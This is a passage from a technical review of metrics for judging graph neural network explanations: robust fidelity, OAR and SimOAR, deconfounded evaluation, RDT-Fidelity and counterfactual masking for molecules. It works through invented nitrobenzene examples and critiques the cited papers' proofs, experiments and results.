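Plain fidelity can fail this condition even for a perfect explainer. In an example adapted from Zheng and colleagues, each graph has a huge number of randomly connected nodes, and a share $q$ of the graphs also have a cycle running through every node. The model outputs "yes" if a graph contains the cycle and isn't unusually sparse. The cycle is the right explanation, but the model outputs "no" both when it gets the cycle alone, because the cycle is sparse, and when the evaluator deletes the cycle. Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are therefore both $q$, and their difference is 0.

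Now take an explainer that marks a random half of the edges. Neither half contains the complete cycle, so the model answers "no" both times and the difference is 0 again. (Zheng and colleagues give the random explanation a positive difference when $q$ is above one half, but their definitions lead to a tie. A tie is enough to break the condition.)

Deleting a tenth of the edges distinguishes the two explainers. If the explainer marked the cycle, deleting a tenth of the marked edges breaks the cycle, while deleting a tenth of the others leaves it intact and the graph dense. The difference is $q - 0 = q$. If the explainer marked a random half of the edges, deleting a tenth of either half breaks the cycle, so the difference is $q - q = 0$.

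### The formulas

The method relies on a sampling function $E_\alpha$, which takes a set of edges and includes each one in its sample with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. With $S$ as the explanation subgraph and $c$ as the class being explained,

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = f(G)_c - \mathbb{E}\big[f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))_c\big]$$

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = f(G)_c - \mathbb{E}\big[f(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))_c\big]$$

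where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random samples. The two probabilities work in opposite directions. For Fidelity+, the evaluator deletes the sample, so each explanation edge disappears with probability $\alpha_1$. For Fidelity−, the evaluator keeps the sample along with the explanation, so each of the other edges survives with probability $\alpha_2$. Removing little therefore requires a small $\alpha_1$ and a large $\alpha_2$.

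| $\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_2$ | Input for Fidelity+ | Input for Fidelity− | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | the complement | the explanation alone | the plain scores |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | the graph without about a tenth of the explanation | the graph without about a tenth of everything else | robust fidelity as Zheng and colleagues use it |
| 0 | 1 | the whole graph | the whole graph | always 0 |

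The bottom row has no out-of-distribution problem, but it gives every explanation the same score. Choosing $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ involves a trade-off between keeping inputs close to the training data and producing a measurable effect.

The procedure for one graph is short:

1. Run the model on the whole graph and record the probability of the class.
2. Go through the explanation's edges and delete each one with probability 0.1.
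3. Run the model on the result and subtract its probability from the original one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random draws, 50 times in all, and average the differences. This is the robust Fidelity+.
5. Do the same with the edges outside the explanation to get the robust Fidelity−.

The evaluator then averages over graphs. Zheng and colleagues use the probability of the true label, but the predicted class is better for measuring faithfulness, as with the plain scores. Increasing the number of draws from 10 to 100 barely changed the mean score but made it more stable. With 50 draws, the scores took 4 to 17 times as long to compute as the plain ones. For the GCN on MUTAG, the time rose from 57 seconds to 302. Their code is available through the TrustAI4S Lab's project page, *Robust fidelity*.

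### Nitrobenzene again

In the invented nitrobenzene example, removing one N–O bond lowers the probability of "mutagenic" by 0.10, removing both lowers it by 0.35, and removing any other bond lowers it by 0.02. We assume these drops add up when several bonds are removed at once.

If the explanation marks the two N–O bonds and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the evaluator deletes exactly one of them with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ and both with probability $0.01$. The robust Fidelity+ is $0.18 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.35 = 0.0215$. For Fidelity−, the evaluator deletes each of the other seven bonds with probability 0.1, so the expected loss is $7 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.014$.

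For the explanation that marks two ring bonds, Fidelity+ is $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.004$. The bonds outside this explanation are the five other ring and C–N bonds and the two N–O bonds, so Fidelity− is $5 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.0215 = 0.0315$.

| Explanation | Plain Fidelity+ | Plain Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two N–O bonds | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.0215 | 0.014 |
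| two ring bonds | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.004 | 0.0315 |

The N–O bonds now do better on both scores. The probability that the model is given a two-bond fragment is zero or negligible. When the evaluator samples from seven bonds, 97% of the draws remove two or fewer bonds.

A robust Fidelity+ of 0.0215 is small mostly because 81% of the draws delete neither N–O bond, so it doesn't mean that the nitro group accounts for 2% of the prediction. Robust fidelity values are useful only for ranking explanations of the same size, for the same model and the same $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$.

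Sampling error can change that order. With 50 draws, the N–O pair's Fidelity+ has a standard error of about 0.007, a third of the score. For small explanations, the evaluator can avoid this error by evaluating every subset of the marked edges and weighting each by its probability. Two bonds have 4 subsets and six bonds have 64, which takes about as much computation as 50 random draws.

Counting changed classes gives both explanations here a robust Fidelity+ of exactly 0, just as with the plain score, so it can't separate them. Zheng and colleagues define a class-counting version and report similar improvements with it, but they average their scores over many graphs, some of them close to the threshold.

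### What the proof assumes

Zheng and colleagues prove that the difference between plain Fidelity+ and Fidelity− is well-behaved in a simple setting where every graph with $n$ nodes can occur, the label depends on whether the graph contains a fixed subgraph, and the classifier is always right. Because every such graph can occur, no masked graph can be out of distribution.

Their main result, Proposition 3, covers classifiers that become less reliable as a graph gets further from the typical ones: if the nearest typical graph differs by $d$ edges, the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier with probability $(1/(d+1))^\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, this is 0.93 one edge away and 0.71 thirty edges away. Each class has its own motif, and a graph that contains exactly one class's motif belongs to that class. The explainers in the proof return the complete motif with probability $p$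 and nothing otherwise, so a higher $p$ means a better explainer. By Proposition 3, in the limit of large graphs and small classifier errors, the difference between the robust scores rises with $p$ and so ranks the explainers correctly.

This is reasonable support for the idea, but it doesn't cover the score that evaluators actually compute:

- The proof shows that a lower bound on the score rises with $p$. A lower bound can rise while the score itself falls.
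- The proof sets $\alpha_1 = k/(2n^2)$, where $k$ is smaller than the number of edges in the smallest motif. BA-2Motifs has 25 nodes per graph and a smallest motif of 5 edges, so $\alpha_1$ is at most 0.0032, about a thirtieth of the 0.1 used in practice.
- Real explainers usually return part of a motif plus some irrelevant edges, but the proof considers only explainers that return all of it or nothing.
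- In the limit that the proof takes, $\delta$ shrinks so fast that the classifier is almost always right within $k$ edges of a typical graph.

The last assumption matters most, because a model that is unreliable after losing two or three edges would undermine the robust scores too.

### Degrading a correct explanation in steps

To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues damaged ground-truth explanations by known amounts. They removed 0, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the true edges and added 0 to 90% of the other edges in the same steps, with ten random versions of each of the 36 combinations. They compared each score with the edit distance, the number of edge changes between the damaged explanation and the true one.

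They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). The ideal value is −1 for Fidelity+, which should fall as the edit distance grows, and 1 for Fidelity−, which should rise. The models were GCNs and GINs trained on BA-2Motifs, MUTAG and two node-classification tasks, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, in which small cycles or 3-by-3 grids are attached to a large tree.

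| Model and dataset | Fidelity+, plain | Fidelity+, robust | Fidelity−, plain | Fidelity−, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
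| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |

The improvement is large for the GCN on MUTAG and for most of the tree tasks. It is small for both models on BA-2Motifs and for the GIN on MUTAG, where the plain scores already worked fairly well. Even so, plain Fidelity+ for the GCN on BA-2Motifs was highest for explanations that lacked half of the true motif.

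The perfect correlations are easier to achieve than they look. Zheng and colleagues computed each one with the share of added edges held fixed, then averaged the results, so each ranking has only six positions, one for each share of missing true edges. The test shows that robust fidelity detects when an explanation is missing true edges, but not whether it detects irrelevant ones.

For the GIN on Tree-Grid, every score ranks the explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN, which was designed for classifying whole graphs, generalises poorly to nodes. But it reached 97% accuracy on the Tree-Grid test nodes, compared with 94% for the GCN, and robust fidelity worked perfectly for the GCN. More likely, cutting grid edges raises this GIN's probability for the correct class, so an explanation that marks more of the grid gets a lower Fidelity+. The signs of the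 individual changes would show whether this is the cause. If it is, using the absolute change might help.

The MUTAG result also depends on the annotation. Both models were right on only 81 to 82% of the test molecules, so they may not rely on the annotated nitro and amine groups. A separate question is whether agreement with a known motif validates a metric at all.

### Two cases, and what the numbers don't mean

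Zheng and colleagues also picked one graph each from BA-2Motifs and MUTAG. For each graph, they scored the correct explanation against a deliberately bad one that differed from it by ten edge changes and contained no information about the label.

| Graph | Explanation | Fidelity+, plain | Fidelity−, plain | Fidelity+, robust | Fidelity−, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | correct | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.169 | 0.002 |
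| BA-2Motifs | wrong | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| MUTAG | correct | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.092 | 0.303 |
| MUTAG | wrong | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.056 | 0.352 |

The plain scores rank the wrong explanation above the correct one in both graphs, and on MUTAG the wrong explanation has a nearly perfect Fidelity−. The robust scores rank the correct explanation higher every time.

However, the robust Fidelity− of the correct MUTAG explanation is 0.303, which means that deleting about a tenth of the edges outside the annotated group lowers the model's predicted probability by 0.30 on average. Either the model relies on those edges, or its output is already distorted after a few deletions. Robust fidelity doesn't distinguish these cases. The correct explanation also scores only 0.05 better than the wrong one. In *Extended Abstract*, a short version of the paper, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues concede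 that their method "cannot avoid the OOD problem" and only alleviates it.

### Edges that matter only together

Writing out the average over draws shows what the robust Fidelity+ measures:

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \sum_{T \subseteq S} \alpha_1^{|T|}(1-\alpha_1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\big(f(G)_c - f(G \setminus T)_c\big)$$

The sum covers every subset $T$ of the explanation's edges. The plain Fidelity+ uses only the full set, which has a weight of $\alpha_1^{|S|}$ in this sum, or 0.01 for two bonds and 0.000001 for six. Most of the score comes from deleting one edge at a time, which supplies 0.018 of the 0.0215 for the N–O pair. Robust fidelity therefore measures how sensitive the prediction is to losing an edge or two, rather than giving a cleaner estimate of the plain score.

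The difference matters when any one of several edges is enough to support a prediction. Suppose the probability stays at 0.90 as long as any one of four bonds remains, and falls to 0.30 once all four are gone. An explainer that marks these four bonds should get a high Fidelity+, and its plain score is 0.60. Its robust score is $0.1^4 \times 0.60 = 0.00006$, and there is only a 0.5% chance that any of 50 draws deletes all four. Another explainer marks four unimportant bonds, each of which lowers the probability by 0.001 when deleted. Its robust score is $4 \times 0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0004$, which is higher than the first explainer's. With $\alpha_1 = 0.5$, the scores would be 0.0375 for the first explainer and 0.002 for the second.

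Repeated groups cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a model outputs 0.90 if at least one nitro group is intact and 0.30 otherwise, and that cutting either N–O bond in a group ruins it. In a molecule with one group, marking it gives a robust Fidelity+ of $0.19 \times 0.60 = 0.114$, where 0.19 is the probability of ruining a group. In a molecule with two groups, marking both gives $0.19^2 \times 0.60 = 0.022$. The explanations are equally correct, and both have a plain Fidelity+ of 0.60, but the molecule with one group contributes about five times as much to an average over the dataset.

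As with the plain score, marking only one of the two groups gives a Fidelity+ of 0, although one group is enough for the prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes a general tension between faithful explanations, which highlight all possible causes of a prediction, and minimal ones, which highlight just enough to determine the class. In some tasks, a minimal explanation has no faithfulness at all.

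### Explanation size

Zheng and colleagues say openly that their scores don't solve the size problem, which *Zorro* (2021), a paper that introduces another explainer, had pointed out for plain Fidelity+. Nitrobenzene shows how padding helps:

| Explanation | Robust Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|
| two N–O bonds | 0.0215 | 0.014 |
| two N–O bonds and the C–N bond | 0.0235 | 0.012 |
| the whole molecule | 0.0355 | 0 |

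Adding a bond to an explanation improves both robust fidelity scores if losing that bond lowers the predicted probability even slightly. Evaluators therefore still have to compare explanations at equal sparsity.

Size also affects how far the inputs are from the training data. In a molecule with 30 bonds and a 6-bond explanation, the robust Fidelity+ deletes 0.6 bonds on average and the robust Fidelity− deletes 2.4. In a graph with 500 edges and a 5-edge explanation, the robust Fidelity− deletes about 50 edges, which may well be enough to make the graph unfamiliar to the classifier. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) list this as a weakness of their earlier method, along with the possibility that a classifier is unreliable even after a slight change to its input.

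The formulas treat each edge independently, but *F-Fidelity* restates the method as deleting a fixed number of elements, $\alpha_1$ times the size of the explanation, rounded down. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, this number is zero for any explanation with fewer than ten edges, so the robust Fidelity+ of such an explanation is always 0. The two papers also define the Fidelity− parameter in opposite ways. In the original paper it is 0.9, the share of the graph outside the explanation that the evaluator keeps, while in *F-Fidelity* it is 0.1, the share that the evaluator removes. Copying either value into the other paper's code would delete nine-tenths of that part of the graph.

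### Choosing how many edges to remove

Zheng and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for both $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, using the GCNs. The scores agreed best with the edit distance at $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for Fidelity+ became positive, when it should be negative, once $\alpha_1$ rose above about 0.2. BA-2Motifs was much less sensitive.

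The best values lie at the edge of the range tested, so smaller deletions might work better still. The proof also supports smaller deletions, but with $\alpha_1 = 0.01$ almost every draw would remove no edges from a small explanation, so 50 draws would be far too few.

They also checked how closely the sampled graphs resemble the original graphs in BA-2Motifs. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, to represent each graph's connections as two numbers. The motifs and complements were far from the original graphs in this representation, while graphs missing a tenth of the edges in question were among them. This supports the method for a synthetic dataset in which all nodes have the same features. But a molecule that has lost a single bond may look just as typical by this measure and still be chemically impossible.

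A new dataset has no ground truth for tuning $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, so it makes sense to score the explainers at several values, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for $\alpha_1$. If their order changes, as it did in the example with four backup bonds, the choice of $\alpha_1$ determines which explainer scores best.

The evaluator should also sample whole bonds. If it sampled each bond's two directed edges separately, with a removal probability of 0.1, about 95% of the bonds that lost an edge would still carry messages in one direction.

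The formulas describe deleting the sampled edges while keeping every atom, but an evaluator could instead suppress the messages along those edges. Di Mauro and colleagues group robust fidelity with other corrections that change the evaluator's perturbation but not the explainer's own intervention.

### Later tests and current practice

*F-Fidelity*, by several of the same researchers, contains the most informative test of robust fidelity outside graphs. They added noise to a growing share of each image classifier explanation, producing six versions whose order of quality they knew in advance. A Fidelity+ score should ideally have a correlation of −1 with the amount of noise.

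With Grad-CAM explanations on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, robust fidelity got 0.20 when its scores were summarised over all explanation sizes. That was better than plain fidelity's 0.81 but still had the wrong sign. Robust fidelity got −1.00 with a different explainer on CIFAR-100 and with both explainers on the larger Tiny-ImageNet. Removing fewer pixels was evidently enough for only some combinations of model and explainer, so the newer method also fine-tunes the model on randomly masked inputs.

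*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* uses a more general definition, in which the evaluator samples changes to the explanation or its complement from any distribution of allowed modifications, such as deleting each edge with a fixed probability. Evaluators can therefore choose better distributions, such as ones whose changes respect the rules of chemistry, but they also have to report which one they used.

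Plain fidelity remains common. Zhang and colleagues still define the unsampled scores in their 2026 paper, though they rely mainly on another metric. Proszewska and Siddharth note that GNN evaluations often neglect distribution shift. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports fidelity only for completeness, because distribution shift can distort it and redundant explanations tend to score well. Its main results use agreement with human annotations, which avoids unfamiliar inputs but measures whether explanations are plausible to people, rather than faithful to the model.

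## Replacing the removed part or weighting by realism

Robust fidelity keeps the model's inputs close to its training data by removing very little from each graph. An evaluator can instead replace the removed part with something plausible, or delete edges at random and give less weight to the resulting graphs that look unrealistic. Both approaches leave the trained GNN unchanged, but they need a standard for what a realistic graph looks like, which often comes from a second trained model.

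### OAR and SimOAR

Fang and colleagues call their score OOD-resistant adversarial robustness (OAR). Adversarial robustness is the size of the smallest change to an input that changes a model's prediction. To score an explanation, they hold its subgraph fixed and count the minimum number of edges outside it that they would have to add or delete to change the predicted class. That number should be high if the explanation contains nearly everything the model relies on.

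The number is hard to compute because the search covers an enormous set of edited graphs. For a very good explanation, there may be no edit that changes the class. Fang and colleagues therefore make a fixed amount of change instead and measure its effect on the prediction.

1. Train a variational graph autoencoder (VGAE) on the dataset. This network compresses a graph into node vectors and then reconstructs from them which nodes are connected.
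2. For the graph under evaluation, delete a fixed number of randomly chosen edges outside the explanation. The number is a set share $R$ of all the graph's edges.
3. Run the GNN on the result and record the probability of the originally predicted class.
4. Run the VGAE on the same graph and record its reconstruction loss $L$, which tends to be high for graphs unlike the training data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and average the probabilities, weighting each one by $1/L$.

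$$\text{OAR}(S) = \sum_i w_i\, f(G'_i)_c, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j}$$

Here $G'_i$ is the $i$-th edited graph. A higher score is better.

Explanations of the invented nitrobenzene model can also be scored without the weights, by deleting two unmarked bonds in each draw. If the explanation marks the two N–O bonds, every draw removes two ring or C–N bonds, and the score is 0.86. If it marks two ring bonds, some draws remove one or both N–O bonds, and the average over all 21 possible pairs is 0.81. The explanation that marks the nitro group therefore scores higher.

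The weights help only if the unrealistic graphs are also the misleading ones. Suppose three draws for the ring explanation give probabilities of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.55, and the VGAE's loss is twice as high on the last graph, which has lost its nitro group. The weighted average is 0.80 and the plain average is 0.76, so the weighting partly hides the evidence that the ring bonds are a poor explanation. The loss also depends only on which atoms are connected, not on their elements.

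SimOAR, the simplified version of OAR, drops the VGAE, which took 93.7% of OAR's running time to train on MNIST-sp, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits in graph form. Graphs with the same number of deletions also tended to get similar weights, so SimOAR keeps $R$ small and takes a plain average. It is nearly the same as robust Fidelity−, except that SimOAR deletes a fixed number of edges and reports the remaining probability instead of the drop in probability.

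Fang and colleagues tested both scores with six explainers on Mutagenicity, MNIST-sp and two synthetic datasets, BA3 and TR3. In TR3, a house, cycle or crane motif on a tree-shaped base determines the label. They used recall, the share of the annotated true edges that an explainer marks, as the reference. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs of explainers each score puts in the same order as recall. Random ordering would match recall on 7.5 pairs on average.

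| Dataset | Explanation alone | Deconfounded evaluation | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| TR3 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| MNIST-sp | 4 | 4 | 13 | 15 |
| Mutagenicity | 11 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| All 60 pairs | 35 | 36 | 57 | 54 |

"Explanation alone" is the probability the model gives when it receives only the explanation, as in Fidelity−. The counts are derived from the average scores that Fang and colleagues report. Five counts differ by one pair from those implied by the published coefficients, because the paper mislabels a few ranks.

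OAR's large lead is in averages over many graphs. For individual explanations in node classification, OAR clearly beat the explanation-alone score on BA-Shapes (0.54 against 0.31) but only slightly on Tree-Grid (0.44 against 0.41). If the coefficient is again the share of pairs in the right order, chance would give 0.5 when there are no ties, so neither score is much use for judging a single explanation on Tree-Grid.

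Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR over OAR. SimOAR took 0.96 milliseconds per graph on Mutagenicity, compared with 1.78 for OAR and 0.13 for running the model on the explanation alone. With SimOAR, users also don't have to trust a VGAE that is as opaque as the GNN.

Both scores can be too high when a molecule has more than one copy of the group the model relies on. The earlier model outputs 0.90 if at least one nitro group is intact and 0.30 otherwise. In a molecule with 30 bonds and two nitro groups, suppose an explainer marks two irrelevant ring bonds and the evaluator deletes 3 of the other 28. Only 3% of draws break both groups, so the useless explanation scores 0.88 out of a possible 0.90. With a single nitro group, it would score 0.78.

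### Deconfounded evaluation

*Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the explanation and generates a new graph around it. The paper starts from a TR3 graph that a GNN classified as "house". When the GNN received only the house, it gave "house" a probability of 0.21. When it received another fragment with less of the relevant information, it gave "house" a probability of 0.70.

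They describe the problem with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one variable affects another. The explanation $S$ affects the model's output $Y$. The distribution shift $D$ combines the training data, the model's weights and the explainer. $D$ affects both which subgraph the explainer selects and how the model responds to it, so $D$ is a confounder, a common cause that links $S$ and $Y$ in addition to the effect of $S$ on $Y$.

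Back-door adjustment, the usual remedy, is impossible here because it compares cases that share the same value of the confounder, and nobody can observe $D$. The survey *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (2023) adds that the method is often impractical for graphs in general, since researchers rarely know all the confounders and the data are too complex to sort by them.

Front-door adjustment avoids measuring the confounder. It needs a mediator, a variable that carries the whole effect of $S$ on $Y$ and that $D$ does not affect directly. Wu and colleagues use a generated graph $G^*$ that contains $S$ and resembles the data:

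$$P(Y \mid do(S)) = \sum_{G^*} P(G^* \mid S) \sum_{S'} P(Y \mid G^*, S')\,P(S')$$

Here $do(S)$ means that the evaluator sets the explanation to $S$ instead of letting the explainer choose it. The first factor is the probability of each completed graph given $S$. The inner sum averages the model's output on that graph over all the explanations $S'$ that might have led to it.

For one trained GNN, the inner sum does no work. The model receives only $G^*$, so its output is $f(G^*)$ whatever $S'$ was, and the probabilities $P(S')$ add up to 1. What remains is

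$$\sum_{G^*} P(G^* \mid S)\, f(G^*)_c$$

which is the average output over generated graphs that contain the explanation. Wu and colleagues hold that filling in without the adjustment is biased. That could be true if the model's weights varied, as their definition of $D$ allows, but an evaluator explains one fixed model. The quality of the score therefore depends on the generator.

Their generator is a conditional VGAE. Its encoder takes both the full graph and the explanation, and its decoder proposes edges. The model is trained to restore missing edges, to give graphs with the same label similar representations, and to produce graphs that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

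The rankings improved in their own test. On TR3 and MNIST-sp, the reference was precision, the share of marked edges that belong to the true explanation. The Spearman correlation with precision rose from 0.011 to 0.943 on TR3 and from −0.142 to 0.943 on MNIST-sp. On Graph-SST2, a set of film reviews represented as graphs, the reference came from 70 volunteers, and the correlation rose only from 0.657 to 0.714.

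The MNIST-sp result is fragile. All six explainers scored between 10.77% and 12.27%, while guessing among the ten digits would give about 10%. Two of the explainers differ by only 0.01 percentage points. Fang and colleagues later ran the same method with a partly different set of explainers and with recall as the reference. The method agreed with recall on 36 of 60 pairs, about as often as the plain score did.

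The generated graphs also reverse only part of the drop in predicted probability. On TR3, the model gave the correct class a probability of 0.958 for whole graphs, 0.438 for true motifs alone and 0.603 for true motifs inside generated graphs, so the generated graphs recovered about a third of the drop. On MNIST-sp they recovered a quarter.

Other generators gave very different scores to the same true explanations under the same GNN:

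| Surroundings of the true explanation | TR3 | MNIST-sp |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.438 | 0.408 |
| random generator | 0.451 | 0.448 |
| standard VGAE | 0.469 | 0.205 |
| VGAE with adversarial training | 0.392 | 0.466 |
| Wu and colleagues' generator | 0.603 | 0.552 |
| the original graph | 0.958 | 0.982 |

A deconfounded score depends on both the GNN being explained and the generative model that fills in the removed part. On MNIST-sp, filling in with a standard VGAE was worse than not filling in.

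Wu and colleagues did not test on molecules, and their generator would work poorly on them because it can only add edges between nodes that the explanation already contains. If the explanation is the two N–O bonds of a nitro group, it contains three atoms, and the only edge the generator could add would join the two oxygens.

### When the generator restores what was removed

An encoder that takes the full graph as input may pass on information about the part the evaluator meant to remove. Training on class labels adds to this risk. If the generated graphs contain evidence of the original class, any explanation will look sufficient.

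Leaving the full graph out of the encoder would not be enough. In the chlorine example from Fang and colleagues, the marked carbon–chlorine bond always occurs alongside the amino group that makes the molecule mutagenic. A generator trained on Mutagenicity is therefore likely to add an amino group when it completes the chlorine fragment. The GNN then predicts "mutagenic", and the chlorine fragment is scored as a good explanation.

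A perfect generator would sample whole molecules that contain the fragment in proportion to how often they occur, so the average output would approach the share of those molecules that the model classifies as mutagenic. For a nitro group, this removes the error that comes from showing the model two isolated bonds. For chlorine, it gives a high score to a fragment the GNN may not use. The score measures how well a fragment predicts the model's output across the dataset, not whether the model uses it.

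OAR and SimOAR avoid this because the surroundings come from the original molecule. If the explainer marks the chlorine, some draws will cut off the amino group, and those draws lower the score.

### RDT-Fidelity: random values from the data

*Zorro* replaces the unselected features with random values from the dataset and so needs no generator. The replacement changes only node features, and every edge stays in place. (Researchers who study language models do something similar when they swap an internal activation for one from another input.)

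The name of the score, RDT-Fidelity, comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress a message before its content is lost. Here the explanation is the compressed message. With $X$ as the matrix of node features and $M$ as a mask that is 1 for selected entries and 0 elsewhere, the evaluator builds

$$Y_S = X \odot M + Z \odot (1 - M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $Z$ contains the random values. RDT-Fidelity is the probability that the model predicts the same class for $Y_S$ as for $X$. *Zorro* estimates it with 100 random draws, so if the class stays the same in 87 of them, the score is 0.87.

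A toy example shows why testing an explanation with one fixed replacement for the removed features is not enough. Suppose a node has three other nodes within two hops, each node has a single number as its feature, and the model predicts class 1 if the four numbers add up to 0 or more. The original prediction is class 1. If the explanation is empty and the evaluator sets every feature to 0, the sum is 0 and the prediction stays the same, so the explanation looks sufficient. But changing one of the zeros to −1 flips the prediction.

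The difference also appears in real data. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, GNNExplainer and another explainer, PGM-Explainer, both preserved a GCN's prediction for 89% of nodes when the other features were 0. With random values, PGM-Explainer scored 0.84 and GNNExplainer 0.71. On PubMed, another citation network, selecting nothing preserved a GAT's prediction for 49% of nodes with zeros and 42% with random values. PubMed has only three classes, so a score of 0.5 is much weaker than it sounds. The stricter version of *Zorro*'s own explainer scored between 0.96 and 0.97 everywhere. Its lead is expected because it keeps adding nodes and features until RDT-Fidelity passes a threshold.

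Each random value is realistic on its own, but the combination may not be, because the evaluator draws each feature separately. This matters less for the citation datasets, which describe a paper by the words in it, since an odd combination of words is still a valid input. A GNN for molecules usually encodes an atom's element as several columns, only one of which is 1, so separate draws could make an atom both carbon and nitrogen, or neither. Copying all the features of a random atom would avoid this, but an oxygen might then replace a carbon that has four bonds. Because the edges never change, the evaluator also can't use the score to judge whether a particular bond matters.

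### Explainers that fill in while they search

Some explainers use the same idea to search for explanations. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* gives the GNN generated graphs in place of the explanation subgraph, and *D4Explainer* bases its search on a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise back into realistic data.

*MixupExplainer* (2023) needs no trained generator. It takes the label-independent part of another randomly chosen graph, attaches it to the candidate explanation with a few random edges, and gives the combined graph to the model. The combined graph has a more typical size than the explanation alone, but the random edges don't follow the rules of chemistry. Finding the label-independent part of the other graph also requires an explanation of that graph. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Soft Masks* that such mixup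 explainers typically rely on soft masks, and propose one that uses hard perturbations.

### Chemically valid replacements

Janisiów and colleagues built counterfactual masking specifically for molecules. The evaluator removes the marked atoms, notes where they were attached, and uses a generator to propose fragments to fill the gap. The score compares the prediction for the original molecule with the average prediction for the new ones.

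They tried two generators. CReM uses only fragments that occur in the same surroundings in ChEMBL, a database of known compounds. It can't fill part of a ring, so it replaces the whole ring if the explainer marks any atom in it. DiffLinker, a diffusion model, places new atoms in three-dimensional space between the remaining pieces. It can complete a partial ring but often produces chemically infeasible molecules.

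They put CReM through the same leakage test as zeroing, in which perfect masking would leave no difference between the paired solubility predictions.

| Masking | One attachment point | Several attachment points | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.81 | 2.52 | 2.91 |
| zero features | 2.08 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| CReM replacement | 1.68 | 1.32 | 1.72 |
| pairs CReM could fill | 88% | 53% | 65% |

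CReM does better than zeroing, but its averages apparently cover only the pairs it could fill, and those may be easier. The remaining difference of 1.68 is also puzzling. The pairs in the first column share the same substructure and attachment point, so a generator given only this information should propose the same range of fragments for both molecules, and the two averages should converge with enough samples. Either there were too few samples, or something about the original fragment, such as its size, influenced the replacement.

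Janisiów and colleagues then used the replacements to compare explainers. Each explainer marked the 10% of atoms that raised the prediction most and, separately, the 10% that lowered it most. The consistency score is the share of cases in which masking those atoms moved the prediction in the expected direction, so 50% is chance. For each of five datasets they trained 18 models. Averaged over the datasets, the scores were:

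| Explainer | Zero features | CReM | DiffLinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 80% | 71% | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 78% | 58% | 54% |
| GNNExplainer | 57% | 57% | 52% |
| Saliency map | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Grad-CAM does best on average with every kind of masking. Integrated Gradients nearly ties with it under zeroing but falls to about GNNExplainer's level under CReM. Janisiów and colleagues suspect that leakage inflates the scores for zeroing. Integrated Gradients probably also benefits from zeroing because it measures contributions relative to a baseline input. If that baseline is all zeros, as is common, zeroing the features repeats the explainer's own intervention. Di Mauro and colleagues found the same kind of advantage when explainer and evaluator removed edges in the same way.

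The comparison is weaker because each explainer's own scores helped determine its test cases. Before the evaluation, the team discarded any new molecule whose replacement atoms, according to those scores, pushed the prediction in the same direction more strongly than the original atoms. Random scores still gave 50%, so the filter alone doesn't produce a good result, but it may help some explainers more than others.

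The measured importance of the marked atoms also differs between the two generators. In a separate experiment on hERG blockers, the team replaced the 20% of atoms that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The predicted class changed for 30% of CReM's molecules and 61% of DiffLinker's. DiffLinker's infeasible molecules may account for part of this difference, in which case the generator has reintroduced the out-of-distribution problem.

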